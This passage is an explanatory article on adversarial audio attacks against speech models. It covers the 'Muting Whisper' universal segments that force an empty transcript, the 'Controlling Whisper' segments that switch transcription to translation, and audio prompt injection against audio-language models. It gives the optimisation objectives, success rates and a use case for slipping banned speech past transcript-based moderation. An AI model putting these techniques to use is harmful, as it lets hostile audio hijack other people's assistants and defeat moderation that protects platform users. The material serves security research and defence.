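# Security of speech models that switch tasks: how sound can override prompts in Whisper and audio-prompted language models

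## How does a speech model know which task to perform?

A speech model is a neural network that takes sound as input and produces text or, in some systems, more sound. The oldest task for these models is speech recognition, which means turning speech into written text in the same language. For years developers built a separate model for each task, such as recognising speech, translating it or identifying its language. Many current models do several of these tasks with one set of weights (the numbers set during training), and an extra input selects the task for a given recording. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from custom-built models toward general ones that take instructions in ordinary language.

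The developer normally chooses that extra input, while the sound usually comes from somebody else, such as a caller, a meeting participant or the person who uploaded a video. Both go into the same network and affect its output, so a recording can change the task as well as supply the material for it. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) built a short sound that, when placed before French speech, made a model in transcription mode produce English translations. This is possible because of how these models represent the task, which is easiest to see in OpenAI's Whisper.

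### From sound to text in Whisper

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They used a language detector to sort the pairs. If the speech and transcript were in the same language, the pair became a transcription example. If the transcript was in English but the speech was not, it became a translation example, and these examples made up 125,000 hours of the data. The training set therefore included French recordings with either French or English text, and a label marked the task for each example.

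A recording starts as samples, 16,000 numbers per second that measure the air pressure at the microphone. Whisper handles 30 seconds at a time. Software first converts the samples to a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid in which each column gives the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, with a new window every 10 milliseconds. (The later large-v3 version uses 128 bands, according to OpenAI's *Whisper* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.) Thirty seconds make 3,000 columns, which two small convolution layers reduce to 1,500 positions. The encoder, a stack of Transformer layers, then produces a vector for each position that summarises the sound there, taking the surrounding sound into account. The encoder gets no information about the task, so its output for a given recording is the same whether the developer wants a transcript or a translation.

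The decoder produces the text, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special symbol, and the special symbols carry the settings. Radford and colleagues fixed their order:

1. a start token;
2. a language token, one of 99, or a no-speech token if the segment contains no speech;
3. a task token, which selects transcription or translation into English;
4. an optional token that turns timestamps off;
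5. the text itself;
6. an end token, at which decoding stops.

An attack in *Muting Whisper* (2024) uses a sound that makes Whisper produce its end token immediately, leaving an empty transcript. Other projects have adopted a format much like Whisper's. NVIDIA's Canary model also takes a task tag at the decoder, and *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) introduced OWSM, an open model that extends the format to translation between any two languages.

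Whisper was trained to predict nearly all of this sequence, including the task token. In use, software inserts the task token and the model continues from there. According to the page for OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the model transcribes by default, and a caller who wants a translation passes a setting. But the model predicts the language token from the sound unless the caller supplies it, so in ordinary use the recording already determines one of the control tokens.

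Text can also come before the start token. During training, Radford and colleagues sometimes put the transcript of the preceding segment there so that the decoder could use earlier sentences to resolve unclear audio. Developers now use this position for hints, such as the spelling of product names. These hints give only weak control over the output. OpenAI's guide to file transcription limits the hint to 224 tokens and warns that Whisper "doesn't follow instructions like a general-purpose text model".

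### The task is a condition on probabilities

Raina and Gales write the whole process as one equation:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x},\mathcal{T})=\prod_{m}P(y_m\mid y_{<m},\mathbf{x},\mathcal{T};\theta)$$

Here **x** is the sequence of sound samples, **y** is the sequence of output tokens, *y*ₘ is the token at position *m*, and *y*₍<ₘ₎ is all the tokens before it. The task, transcription or translation, is 𝒯, and the model's weights are θ. The vertical bar means "given", and the large Π multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens to give the probability of the whole text. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, appends the most likely token to the text so far and repeats until the end token is chosen.

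The task appears to the right of the bar, next to the sound. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes the same probability with the encoder's output and the prompt tokens listed side by side. Neither formula guarantees that the output will follow the requested task. Whisper has one decoder, which combines all its inputs using arithmetic learned from examples, whereas an ordinary program might have separate translation code that runs only when the developer asks for translation.

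Added sound can outweigh the task token. A decoder gives each candidate token a score, and the odds between two candidates depend exponentially on the gap between their scores. Suppose a recording opens with the word "bonjour", and the transcription token helps to put "Bonjour" 4 points ahead of "Hello". The odds are then about 55 to 1 in favour of "Bonjour". If an added sound moves the gap by 5 points, "Hello" leads by 1 point, at odds of nearly 3 to 1. Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, then outputs "Hello", even though the task token is unchanged. From the next step on, "Hello" is part of *y*₍<ₘ₎, which tends to make further English words more likely.

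The language token also influences the output without guaranteeing it. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) explains that after a French language token the output will "probably" be French, because French tokens then have higher conditional probabilities.

Whisper's turbo version shows that a task token can lose its effect when further training leaves out the task. OpenAI made turbo by cutting the large model's decoder from 32 layers to 4 and training it further. This training used transcription data but no translation data, according to Wolfram's *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Turbo*. When users ask turbo to translate, it returns text in the original language, according to a copy of OpenAI's instructions on the code-hosting site GitLink. The software still inserts the translation token, but the weights no longer give it its former effect. An attacker can therefore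 use sound to trigger only a task that the weights can perform, and Raina and Gales include that restriction in their definition of the attack.

### Word error rate and BLEU

To tell which task a model has performed, researchers compare its output with a reference text. Word error rate counts the words that the model substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), and divides by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

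$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

A lower word error rate is better. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* reports a rate of 3.31% for OpenAI's newest file-transcription model, on a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Inserted words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, since every reference word is a deletion, and a fluent transcript in the wrong language can score worse than an empty one. Harmless differences in spelling and formatting also raise the rate. Radford and colleagues found that standardising both before scoring cut the rate by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in how the reference transcript split words.

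BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many short word sequences, normally of one to four words, the output shares with a reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

Raina and Gales scored Whisper's output for French speech against English references. In transcription mode, where the model correctly wrote French, the word error rate was 115% and BLEU was 0.42. In translation mode, the word error rate was 55.3% and BLEU was 17.4. A word error rate of 55% would be very poor for a transcript, but for a translation it partly reflects the many ways to phrase one sentence. Readers therefore need to check what the reference was before treating a score as evidence of damage. For this reason, security papers often add an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended result occurs.

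### Joining audio to a text prompt

Whisper offers two tasks, specified by a task token. A speech language model, meaning a large language model that takes audio as input, uses a text prompt instead. In the prompt, the developer or user can ask for any task they can put into words.

The older way to connect speech to a language model is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and passes it to the language model. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (Yang, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) lists ease of construction as the main advantage of a cascade, and accumulated errors and delay as its drawbacks. A cascade also loses anything the transcript cannot capture, such as a sarcastic tone. End-to-end models skip the transcript and feed a representation of the sound directly into the language model.

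Arora and colleagues describe how these language models generally combine sound with text. An encoder turns the sound into a sequence of representations, and an adapter (often a small network) converts these to *L′* vectors of the length that the language model requires, usually shortening the sequence. An ordinary lookup table turns the text prompt into *N′* vectors of the same length. The model receives sound and instructions in the same form, as one sequence of *L′* + *N′* vectors joined end to end, and predicts the next text token from all of them.

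Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, distinguish three ways of making the join:

- With discrete tokens, the model rounds each piece of encoded sound to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The entry's number becomes a new "word" in the language model's vocabulary. SpeechGPT and GLM-4-Voice work like this.
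- With continuous features, there is no rounding. The adapter projects the encoder's vectors directly into the space of the text vectors, as in SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio.
- Hybrid models feed in both the token embeddings and the projected features.

Rounding speech features to discrete tokens discards a lot of information. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two basic designs under matched conditions. Before further compression, its continuous features took up 819,200 bits per second of speech and its discrete tokens took up 650. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the WavLM encoder, continuous features gave a lower word error rate on clean audiobook speech (1.65% against 2.96%) and a higher BLEU score for English-to-German translation (37.20 against 26.87). Tokens did better at recognising individual speech sounds, and training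 with them took about a quarter of the time. Rounding seems unlikely to protect a model by removing an attacker's fine adjustments, because Chen and colleagues successfully attacked models with discrete tokens as well as models with continuous features.

Audex, which NVIDIA released in July 2026, uses the continuous design. Its encoder has the architecture of Whisper large-v3 and turns 30 seconds of sound into 750 vectors (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*). The user's turn contains a written instruction and a placeholder for the sound. The instruction determines whether the model transcribes the speech or translates it into English, while the surrounding template stays the same. The instruction may take up about ten positions in the sequence, compared with 750 for the recording, though the number of positions alone does not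 determine influence.

Some developers design models to take instructions from audio. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the task tags of an earlier model with natural-language prompts and trained Qwen2-Audio both to analyse recordings and to hold spoken conversations. No system prompt switches between the two uses. If a clip contains typing followed by a spoken question about that sound, the model should answer the question. It therefore has to distinguish instructions from the audio it should analyse within a single stream, with no outside marker of where one ends and the other begins. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that audio can be data and instructions at the same time. They also report that adversarial audio competes with the rest of the input for the model's attention, the mechanism that weights each position in the sequence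 when the model computes the next token.

### Who controls each input

The equation and the recipe above contain every input that can steer a model. They differ in who can normally change them.

| Input | What it affects | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and language tokens | Transcription or translation; the language of the speech | The developer. If nobody sets the language, Whisper predicts it from the audio |
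| Context text and keyword hints | Spelling, names, style | The developer. With long recordings, also the model's own earlier output |
| Text prompt | Any task that words can describe | The developer or the user |
| Audio | The content and, in voice assistants, the commands | Speakers, anyone who makes or alters the file, and any sound source near the microphone |
| Weights | How all the other inputs change the output | Whoever trained, fine-tuned or distributed the model |

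The boundaries are imperfect. Earlier output can serve as context for later audio, so a disturbance in one segment may carry over to the next. Hosting companies can expose more controls than Whisper's basic task setting. Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* service, for example, lets the developer set the task, the language, an initial prompt and a prefix for the output. If an application copied a stranger's text into one of those fields, the stranger would gain part of the developer's control without manipulating the audio. Someone who tampers with the model's weights before release can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

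Most of the research on these models concerns an attacker who can change only the audio. In an audio jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the model should refuse. In audio prompt injection, a third party doctors a recording so that someone else's assistant acts against its user. Chen and colleagues stress that the third party's position is much harder because, unlike the user, a third party cannot see the user's instructions and must keep the attack from being noticed.

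What the attacker knows about the model matters as much as which inputs they can control. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them, while one with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Raina and Gales assume an attacker who designs the sound beforehand on a white-box copy of the model, then alters only the victim's audio and not the task token. This is realistic for Whisper, because OpenAI's *Whisper* repository offers the code and weights to anyone under the permissive MIT licence. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption for speech language models, arguing that many companies publish their models or closely related ones. If the victim runs a different model, the attacker depends on transfer, where a sound made for one model, dataset or prompt also works on another.

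### Adversarial audio before Whisper

A gradient shows how changing each number in a calculation would raise or lower the result. In training, engineers use gradients to adjust a model's weights so that correct outputs become more likely. To make adversarial audio, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the sound instead. Starting from some waveform, the attacker computes how each sample affects the probability of the desired output, shifts the samples slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. The attacker also limits the sound's loudness, and often its length, to keep it unobtrusive. Running this procedure against many recordings at once can produce a universal segment, a fixed piece of sound that works when placed before recordings that weren't used to make it. The segment may sound like a brief noise, and it need not contain words, because it works by altering the network's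 calculations rather than by conveying meaning to a person.

Attacks of this kind are older than multi-task models. According to Raina and Gales, researchers first altered recordings to raise a recogniser's word error rate, and later to make systems such as DeepSpeech output a sentence the attacker chose. Some researchers then made the changes harder to hear. Others looked for universal perturbations, which at first had to line up in time with all of the victim's speech but later did not. For attackers without access to a model's gradients, researchers tried sounds that were developed on a substitute model and also worked on the target, as well as evolutionary search, which keeps the random variations that work best. These recognisers had only one task, so an attacker could only spoil or replace the transcript. With a multi-task model, an attacker could also try to change which task the model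 performs.

### What is in use now

OpenAI is withdrawing Whisper from its paid service. In July 2026, its *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) still advised developers who needed subtitle files to stay with whisper-1, the hosted version. OpenAI gave notice on August 26, and its deprecation table now lists whisper-1 and the endpoint that translates recordings into English for shutdown on February 26, 2027. The current guide recommends gpt-transcribe for finished recordings. Translation moves to gpt-realtime-translate, a separate model that needs a different kind of connection.

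Developers who follow that advice will no longer choose between transcription and translation with a setting on one model. This may not remove the weakness, because taking the setting away from callers does not by itself remove an ability from a model's weights. The new models also accept more steering text than Whisper did. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* announcement lists free-form context, keywords, expected languages and, for live audio, earlier transcribed turns, which also come from audio.

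The shutdown does not affect Whisper's published weights. OpenAI's Hugging Face page for large-v3-turbo, only one of Whisper's versions, lists 7.8 million downloads in one month, and Cloudflare sells transcription with that version for about a twentieth of a US cent per minute. Among newer systems, Audex uses Whisper's encoder architecture, and Qwen2-Audio's encoder was initialized from Whisper's weights.

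Speech models are now offered for much more than transcription. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced a live translation model that accepts speech in more than 70 languages, and a voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, for applications that reason about a spoken request and act on it during the conversation.

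## Can a short sound stop a model from transcribing?

A short sound can stop Whisper from transcribing by making it produce its end token immediately, which leaves the transcript empty however much speech the recording contains. Vyas Raina, Mark Gales and three colleagues built such sounds and presented them in *Muting Whisper* at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024. Muting gives an attacker only crude control, because the transcript is always empty, but it showed that sound could trigger one of the special tokens that steer Whisper's decoder. Raina and Gales then used the same kind of sound to switch the model's task.

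### A sound for a token that has none

The attacker looks for a segment that makes the end token the likeliest first output for many different recordings. *Muting Whisper* writes this objective as:

$$\hat{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}=\arg\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\;p_1p_2\cdots p_J,\qquad p_j=P(y_1=\text{end}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}}\oplus\mathbf{x}^{(j)},\mathbf{y}_0)$$

Here **x̃** is the segment, **x**⁽ʲ⁾ is one of *J* training recordings, and ⊕ joins the segment to the front of the recording. The term *p*ⱼ is the probability that the end token comes first for recording *j*. **y**₀ contains the control tokens for the start, language and task, and *y*₁ is the first token the model produces after them. "Arg max" means the segment that makes the product largest. A very low probability for even one recording makes the whole product small, so the search favours segments that work on all of them.

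With live speech, an attacker does not know what the speaker will say and has no time to compute a new sound for each sentence. A universal segment avoids both problems because the attacker prepares it in advance and plays it before the speech.

The team limited the segment to 0.64 seconds and capped its amplitude so that it was quieter than normal speech. Its spectrogram shows energy spread fairly evenly across all frequencies, so they judged that it would probably sound like static. A listener might therefore hear the segment without finding it suspicious. A 0.64-second segment gives the attacker only 10,240 samples to adjust, while the models in the experiment have between 39 million and 769 million weights. The segments worked just as well on new recordings as on those used to make them, which the team attributes to the small number of adjustable samples.

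The end token is a software symbol with no pronunciation, but the team describes the segment as an "acoustic realization" of it, meaning a sound that the model treats as if it were the token's pronunciation. Whisper also has a check for missing speech, and in the team's tests it did not report "no speech" for any of the recordings. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the segment made Whisper mistake the recording for silence.

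### Eight models muted

The experiment covered four sizes of Whisper (tiny, base, small and medium), each in an English-only and a multilingual version, but not the largest model. The team made a separate segment for each of the eight models, using 2,864 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and tested it on 2,939 others. Each segment took between about half an hour and eight and a half hours to compute on an A100, a data-centre chip.

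The segments muted between 97.8% of the test recordings (multilingual medium model) and 99.7% (English-only tiny model). Transcripts averaged about 18 words without the attack and less than one word with it. A random segment in the same position had no effect, so the muting depends on the particular sound and not just on an interruption before the speech.

The team then tried the same segments on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. The success rate was between 92.4% and 100% for all eight models on all three datasets. An attacker would therefore not need samples of the victim's kind of speech, at least in English.

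The attack failed on only a few recordings, mostly long ones. On the multilingual medium model, the recordings it failed to mute averaged 43 transcribed words without the attack, compared with 17 for those it muted. The attack still shortened the transcripts of the unmuted recordings to 25 words on average. Nearly all the errors were deletions, meaning the model left out speech rather than inventing text.

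This pattern matters for real use because the test recordings were short. The LibriSpeech test set contains 5.1 hours of audio, in recordings that average about six seconds. A segment added to the start of an hour-long meeting recording would fall only in the first of Whisper's 30-second windows, and the experiments do not show that it would stop Whisper from transcribing the rest.

### Which part of the sound decides the first token?

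To see how the attack works, the team measured saliency, which is how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in one part of the input. For the segment, it is the size of a gradient:

$$\tilde{s}=\left\lVert\nabla_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\,P(y_1\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}}\oplus\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}_0)\right\rVert_2$$

A large value means that slightly altering the segment would greatly change the probability of the first token. The same calculation on the samples of the speech gives a second number for comparison. These are the averages for two of the multilingual models:

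| Model | Result | Saliency of the segment | Saliency of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Muted | 835 | 4.8 |
| Tiny | Not muted | 101 | 192 |
| Medium | Muted | 3,371 | 143 |
| Medium | Not muted | 314 | 803 |

When the attack worked, the first token was about 170 times as sensitive to the segment as to the speech on the tiny model, and about 24 times as sensitive on the medium model. When the attack failed, the speech had more influence than the segment.

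The reversal is less general than *Muting Whisper* suggests. Its appendix gives figures for all eight models, and in three of them (English-only base and both versions of small) the segment still had higher saliency than the speech when the attack failed. In all eight, the segment's saliency was at least six times lower when the attack failed than when it succeeded, and the speech's saliency was higher. The averages for failed attacks come from few recordings, only about a dozen for the tiny model.

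Saliency measures the effect of small changes, so it cannot show what would happen without the segment. The comparison with random segments provides that evidence. Together, the two tests support the team's explanation that a successful segment largely determines the first token.

### Other tasks

The team also set the multilingual models to translate into English and placed the existing segments, made for English transcription, before speech in four other languages. This table gives the percentage of recordings muted, with the original transcription result for comparison:

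| Multilingual model | English transcription | French translation | German translation | Russian translation | Korean translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6 | 99.9 | 94.6 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Base | 99.5 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Small | 98.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 97.8 | 10.5 | 50.7 | 21.7 | 15.5 |

The segment for tiny worked almost as well as before, but the one for medium muted only about a tenth of the French recordings. The team suggests that success also falls as a language gets more distant from English. The table only weakly supports this, because Korean was the easiest of the four languages to mute on the small model and French was the hardest on medium.

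The cause of the drop is unclear, since the test changed the task, the language and the dataset together. The task and language tokens are part of **y**₀ in the objective, so changing them alters the probabilities the attacker optimised the segment for. Unfamiliar speech could also have weakened the segment's effect. A test on French transcription would help separate these explanations.

### Other models

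Segments made for one model did not work on another. Those made for tiny muted none of the recordings on base, small or medium, and those made for medium muted none on tiny, base or small.

The team explains this by how the decoder scores tokens. Its last layer produces a vector **q**, and each token *j* has its own vector **w**ⱼ and receives the score **w**ⱼᵀ**q**. A segment succeeds by pushing **q** towards the end token's vector. Ordinary words have similar neighbours in every version of Whisper. For example, "boys" and "Boy" are among the tokens closest to "boy" in all four sizes. The end token's neighbours differ between models, and include "Male" and "Pro" in tiny but "Everyone" and "sound" in medium. If the models share no pronunciation for the end token, each would need its own sound for it.

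This account explains the failed transfers, but it is a poor predictor of which models can share a segment. The team measured how much the end token's position, relative to the word tokens, shifts between two models. They expected a shared segment to be possible if the shift was at most two standard deviations above the average shift for words. By their figures, five of the twelve pairs pass this test, including multilingual tiny and medium, even though a segment made for either model had no effect on the other. The English-only pairs of tiny with base and tiny with medium fail the test, but the team found shared segments for both by optimising each segment against several English-only models at once. One segment muted 98.4% of recordings on tiny and 99.1% on base, and another muted 95.1% on tiny and 98.3% on medium.

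So an attacker needs to know which Whisper model the victim runs, or must prepare for several. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that weaknesses found in one generation of speech recognisers do not necessarily carry over to the next. But some attacks do transfer between Whisper models. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes one that alters the speech itself to cause transcription errors, and audio made with Whisper-small also caused errors in other sizes of Whisper. This attack may transfer better because it does not depend on a token whose representation differs from model to model.

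### Cutting the transcript short

An attacker may not need a completely empty transcript. In August 2025, Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, relaxed the objective so that it also rewards an end token that comes a little later:

$$\hat{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}=\arg\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P(y_t=\text{end}\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}}\oplus\mathbf{x}^{(i)},\mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

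*D* is the number of training recordings, and *Tᵢ* is the number of opening positions that count for recording *i*. The original objective counts only the first position, but the new one averages over several, so a transcript that breaks off after a few words is a partial success. Wong and Shen hoped that this easier goal would allow shorter and quieter segments.

They used the English-only tiny and small Whisper models and recordings of TED talks. Even with the original objective, a segment held to a quarter of the earlier amplitude limit still muted every test recording on tiny and 97.9% on small.

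On tiny, the relaxed objective helped when the segment was shortened to 0.3 seconds. The segment then muted 87.6% of recordings, compared with 37.6% under the original objective. At 0.2 seconds, the original objective did better (21.6% compared with 6.2%).

The evidence for quieter segments is weaker. At an eighth of the earlier amplitude limit, the relaxed objective muted 43.2% of recordings on the tiny model, and the original objective muted 74.2%. Wong and Shen rely instead on word error rate, which reached 97% at half that amplitude. But at that setting the transcripts kept about 90% of their normal length, and a BLEU-based score fell only from 0.65 to 0.56. It is hard to see how nearly every word could be wrong when these two measures changed so little.

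On Whisper small, the search for a segment under the relaxed objective did not converge, which Wong and Shen attribute to limited computing resources. A 0.4-second segment gave a word error rate of 34.2%, about the same as random sound. The evidence for partial suppression therefore comes from Whisper's smallest English model, and mostly from single runs.

Wong and Shen also found that segments made for tiny did not affect small, or the reverse, under either objective. A segment muted nearly every recording when placed at the very start, but only 8.2% on small and 0.5% on tiny when placed half a second in. The effect of position was irregular, and success on tiny returned to 91.2% at 1.5 seconds, but the start was the most reliable position. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, weakened the original attack.

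### Hiding speech from moderators

*Muting Whisper* describes two possible uses for the attack. The harmful one is to get hate speech or other banned material past automated moderation. A person who plays the file would still hear the words, but software that checks only the transcript would find no text in it.

Many moderation systems could be vulnerable to muting. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, inferred from the behaviour of commercial tools that most transcribe the audio and then check the text. Stream's *Audio Moderation* documentation describes a product that transcribes uploaded voice messages and classifies the transcript. Whether muting would defeat a particular service depends on which recogniser it runs and how it handles an empty transcript. A service could, for instance, send a recording to a human moderator if it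 clearly contains speech but yields no text.

Other systems also analyse the sound. Amazon Web Services' *Detecting toxic speech* page says that its tool uses both audio and text cues. According to *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), the games platform Roblox checks live voice chat with a classifier that works directly on raw audio, because transcribing every conversation would be too slow. Roblox trained one version to imitate Whisper's encoder, but the classifier does not write a transcript and so has no end token to trigger. This design has handled a peak of 8,300 requests per second, according to Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025). An attacker might still find a different sound that fools such a classifier.

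The team tested muting only on digital audio. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) points out this limitation and describes attacks that also work through loudspeakers. The limitation makes little difference for moderation, because people who upload a file can edit it directly. They can also choose a short clip, and a failure rate of 2% or 3% would not deter many of them. Their main difficulty is finding out which model the platform uses.

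### Protecting private speech

The beneficial use would be to protect calls from unwanted transcription. If a caller's software added the segment to outgoing speech, an eavesdropper who ran the call through Whisper would get no text, while the other person on the call would hear the words as usual.

Protecting speech from an eavesdropper is harder than evading moderation. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that people under surveillance do not know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses, so protection has to work on unfamiliar models, which muting segments fail to do. An eavesdropper who notices an empty transcript could also cut off the first second of the recording and try again.

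Jin and colleagues built AudioShield, which garbles the transcript instead. A neural network slightly alters the voice throughout the recording, so there is no separate segment to remove. They developed the alteration on an older recogniser, DeepSpeech2, and tested it on models it had not been made for. They counted a recording as protected if at least half the characters in its transcript were wrong. By that measure, AudioShield protected 85.4% of recordings against Whisper-large-v3 and an average of 82.4% against four commercial services.

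The commercial services sometimes returned empty transcripts. Jin and colleagues assumed the service had detected something abnormal and excluded those recordings from their results. For someone trying to avoid attention, an empty transcript may be worse than a wrong one, because it can alert the eavesdropper that the speaker has tampered with the sound.

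## Can a sound switch Whisper from transcription to translation?

A short sound can make Whisper translate when the developer has set it to transcribe. Raina and Gales demonstrated this in *Controlling Whisper* (IEEE Spoken Language Technology Workshop, 2024). When they added their strongest audio segment to the start of French recordings, Whisper produced English text for about 98% of them, and the translations were nearly as good as its normal ones. German, Russian and Korean speech also came out in English, but the translations were clearly worse. This difference in quality matters for deciding whether the sound puts Whisper into its translation mode or only makes it more likely to write English.

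### The model's own translations as the target

As in the muting experiment, the attacker prepares a universal segment on a white-box copy of Whisper and can change only the victim's audio, so the task token is always set to transcription.

In a muting attack, the desired output is the same end token every time. In a task-control attack, every recording needs a different output, because each sentence has its own translation. Raina and Gales got these outputs from Whisper itself. First, they ran each training recording **x**ⱼ in translation mode, with no attack, and saved the text, **t**ⱼ:

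$$\mathbf{t}_j=\arg\max_{\mathbf{y}}P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}_j,\mathcal{T}=\text{translate})$$

Then they set the task to transcription and looked for the segment **x̃** that made those saved translations as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\;\sum_{j}\log P(\mathbf{t}_j\mid\tilde{\mathbf{x}}\oplus\mathbf{x}_j,\mathcal{T}=\text{transcribe})$$

The two formulas differ in the task setting and in the added sound. If the search succeeds, the sound has the same effect as the missing translation token. The attacker needs recordings in the victim's language but no human translators.

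### French speech, English text

Raina and Gales used Whisper medium and excluded the smaller versions, whose translation ability is too weak for the attack to elicit much. The speech came from FLEURS, which contains recordings of the same sentences in 102 languages, with about 12 hours per language. They created the audio segments using its training recordings and tested them on other recordings.

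They made three segments for French. The weak one lasted 0.64 seconds and had a tight amplitude limit. The middle one was the same length but had a limit ten times higher. The strong one lasted 5.12 seconds and had a limit ten times higher than the middle one's.

The table compares Whisper's output with English reference translations. The second column gives the average probability, over all the test recordings, that the output is in a given language, as estimated by LangDetect. COMET scores translations using a neural network trained on human ratings, and higher is better.

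| Setting, French speech | Probability of English (%) | Word error rate (%) | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, no attack | 0.0 | 115 | 0.42 | 14.9 |
| Transcription, weak attack | 42.9 | 91.5 | 8.63 | 16.5 |
| Transcription, middle attack | 62.4 | 79.4 | 11.0 | 32.9 |
| Transcription, strong attack | 98.2 | 57.6 | 17.5 | 47.4 |
| Translation, no attack | 100 | 55.3 | 17.4 | 51.0 |

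Under the strong attack, BLEU was 0.1 points higher than in real translation mode, a difference too small to mean much, and the other two scores were slightly worse. All three were far closer to the scores in translation mode than to those in transcription mode, although the task token had not changed.

### Each recording switches or does not

An average English probability of 42.9% could mean that every output was partly English, or that 43% of the outputs were English and the rest French. Raina and Gales found the second pattern. When they plotted the probability for each recording, nearly all the values lay close to 0 or close to 100%, with little between. If a share *s* of the recordings has a probability near 1 and the rest are near 0, the average is:

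$$s\times 1+(1-s)\times 0=s$$

So the average probability is roughly the share of recordings that switched. A stronger segment switches more recordings but doesn't make each output gradually more English.

The two peaks are limited evidence because language detectors tend to give values near 0 or 100% for any full sentence, so a sentence with a few words in the other language could still fall in one of the peaks. Raina and Gales also measured translation quality. They varied a cut-off on the probability of English and calculated BLEU separately for the outputs above and below it. BLEU jumped when the group above the cut-off contained 43%, 62% and 98% of the recordings for the weak, middle and strong attacks. These shares match the average probabilities of English, so the outputs that the detector labelled English were also those that resembled translations.

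The all-or-nothing pattern is consistent with how Whisper generates text. Each token influences the next, so a small difference at the first word can determine the language of the whole sentence.

Because of this pattern, the weaker segments are more useful to an attacker than you would expect from their averages. An attacker who uploads a file can first test the segment on their own copy of Whisper and choose a recording that switches. That choice isn't available with live speech, where a weak segment would fail more often than it worked.

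### German, Russian and Korean

Raina and Gales then made strong segments for three more languages, using training recordings in each language. The last two columns below compare the attacked output with the text Whisper writes for the same speech in real translation mode. A perfect switch would give a word error rate of zero there.

| Speech | Probability of English under attack (%) | BLEU under attack | BLEU in translation mode | Word error rate against translation mode (%) | Part due to inserted words |
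|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| German | 95.5 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 51.3 | 18.9 |
| Russian | 95.4 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 | 32.7 |
| Korean | 98.1 | 8.46 | 9.68 | 64.1 | 31.7 |

The output language changed almost every time, but translation quality fell. BLEU scores dropped by about 30% for German and Russian. Korean's BLEU score dropped by only 13%, but its COMET score fell by almost half, from 34.9 to 18.4.

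Many of the errors were extra words. For Russian audio, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", which appeared in only one output without the attack. Raina and Gales suggest that the segment had become an "acoustic realization" of the phrase, so Whisper treated the added sound as speech and wrote words for it. Whisper similarly treated the muting segments as the end token.

The search method may have allowed this. The objective scores each token of the saved translation as if all earlier tokens were correct, but in use, Whisper continues from the tokens it has already written. If it opens with a stock English phrase, it can still translate the sentence afterwards, and the phrase stays in the output.

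Insertions account for most of the difference between French and either Russian or Korean. They account for less than half of the difference between French and German, where Whisper also dropped and replaced more words. Deleting the extra words would therefore still leave the German translations worse than normal.

### Is Whisper really in translation mode?

Raina and Gales conclude that Whisper either behaves as if it were in translation mode or carries on transcribing, and that "there are no partial modes". Their published averages allow a rough test of this. If every recording received either a normal translation or a normal transcript, the overall score would be a mixture of the two unattacked scores:

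$$\text{expected score}=s\times\text{score}_{\text{translation}}+(1-s)\times\text{score}_{\text{transcription}}$$

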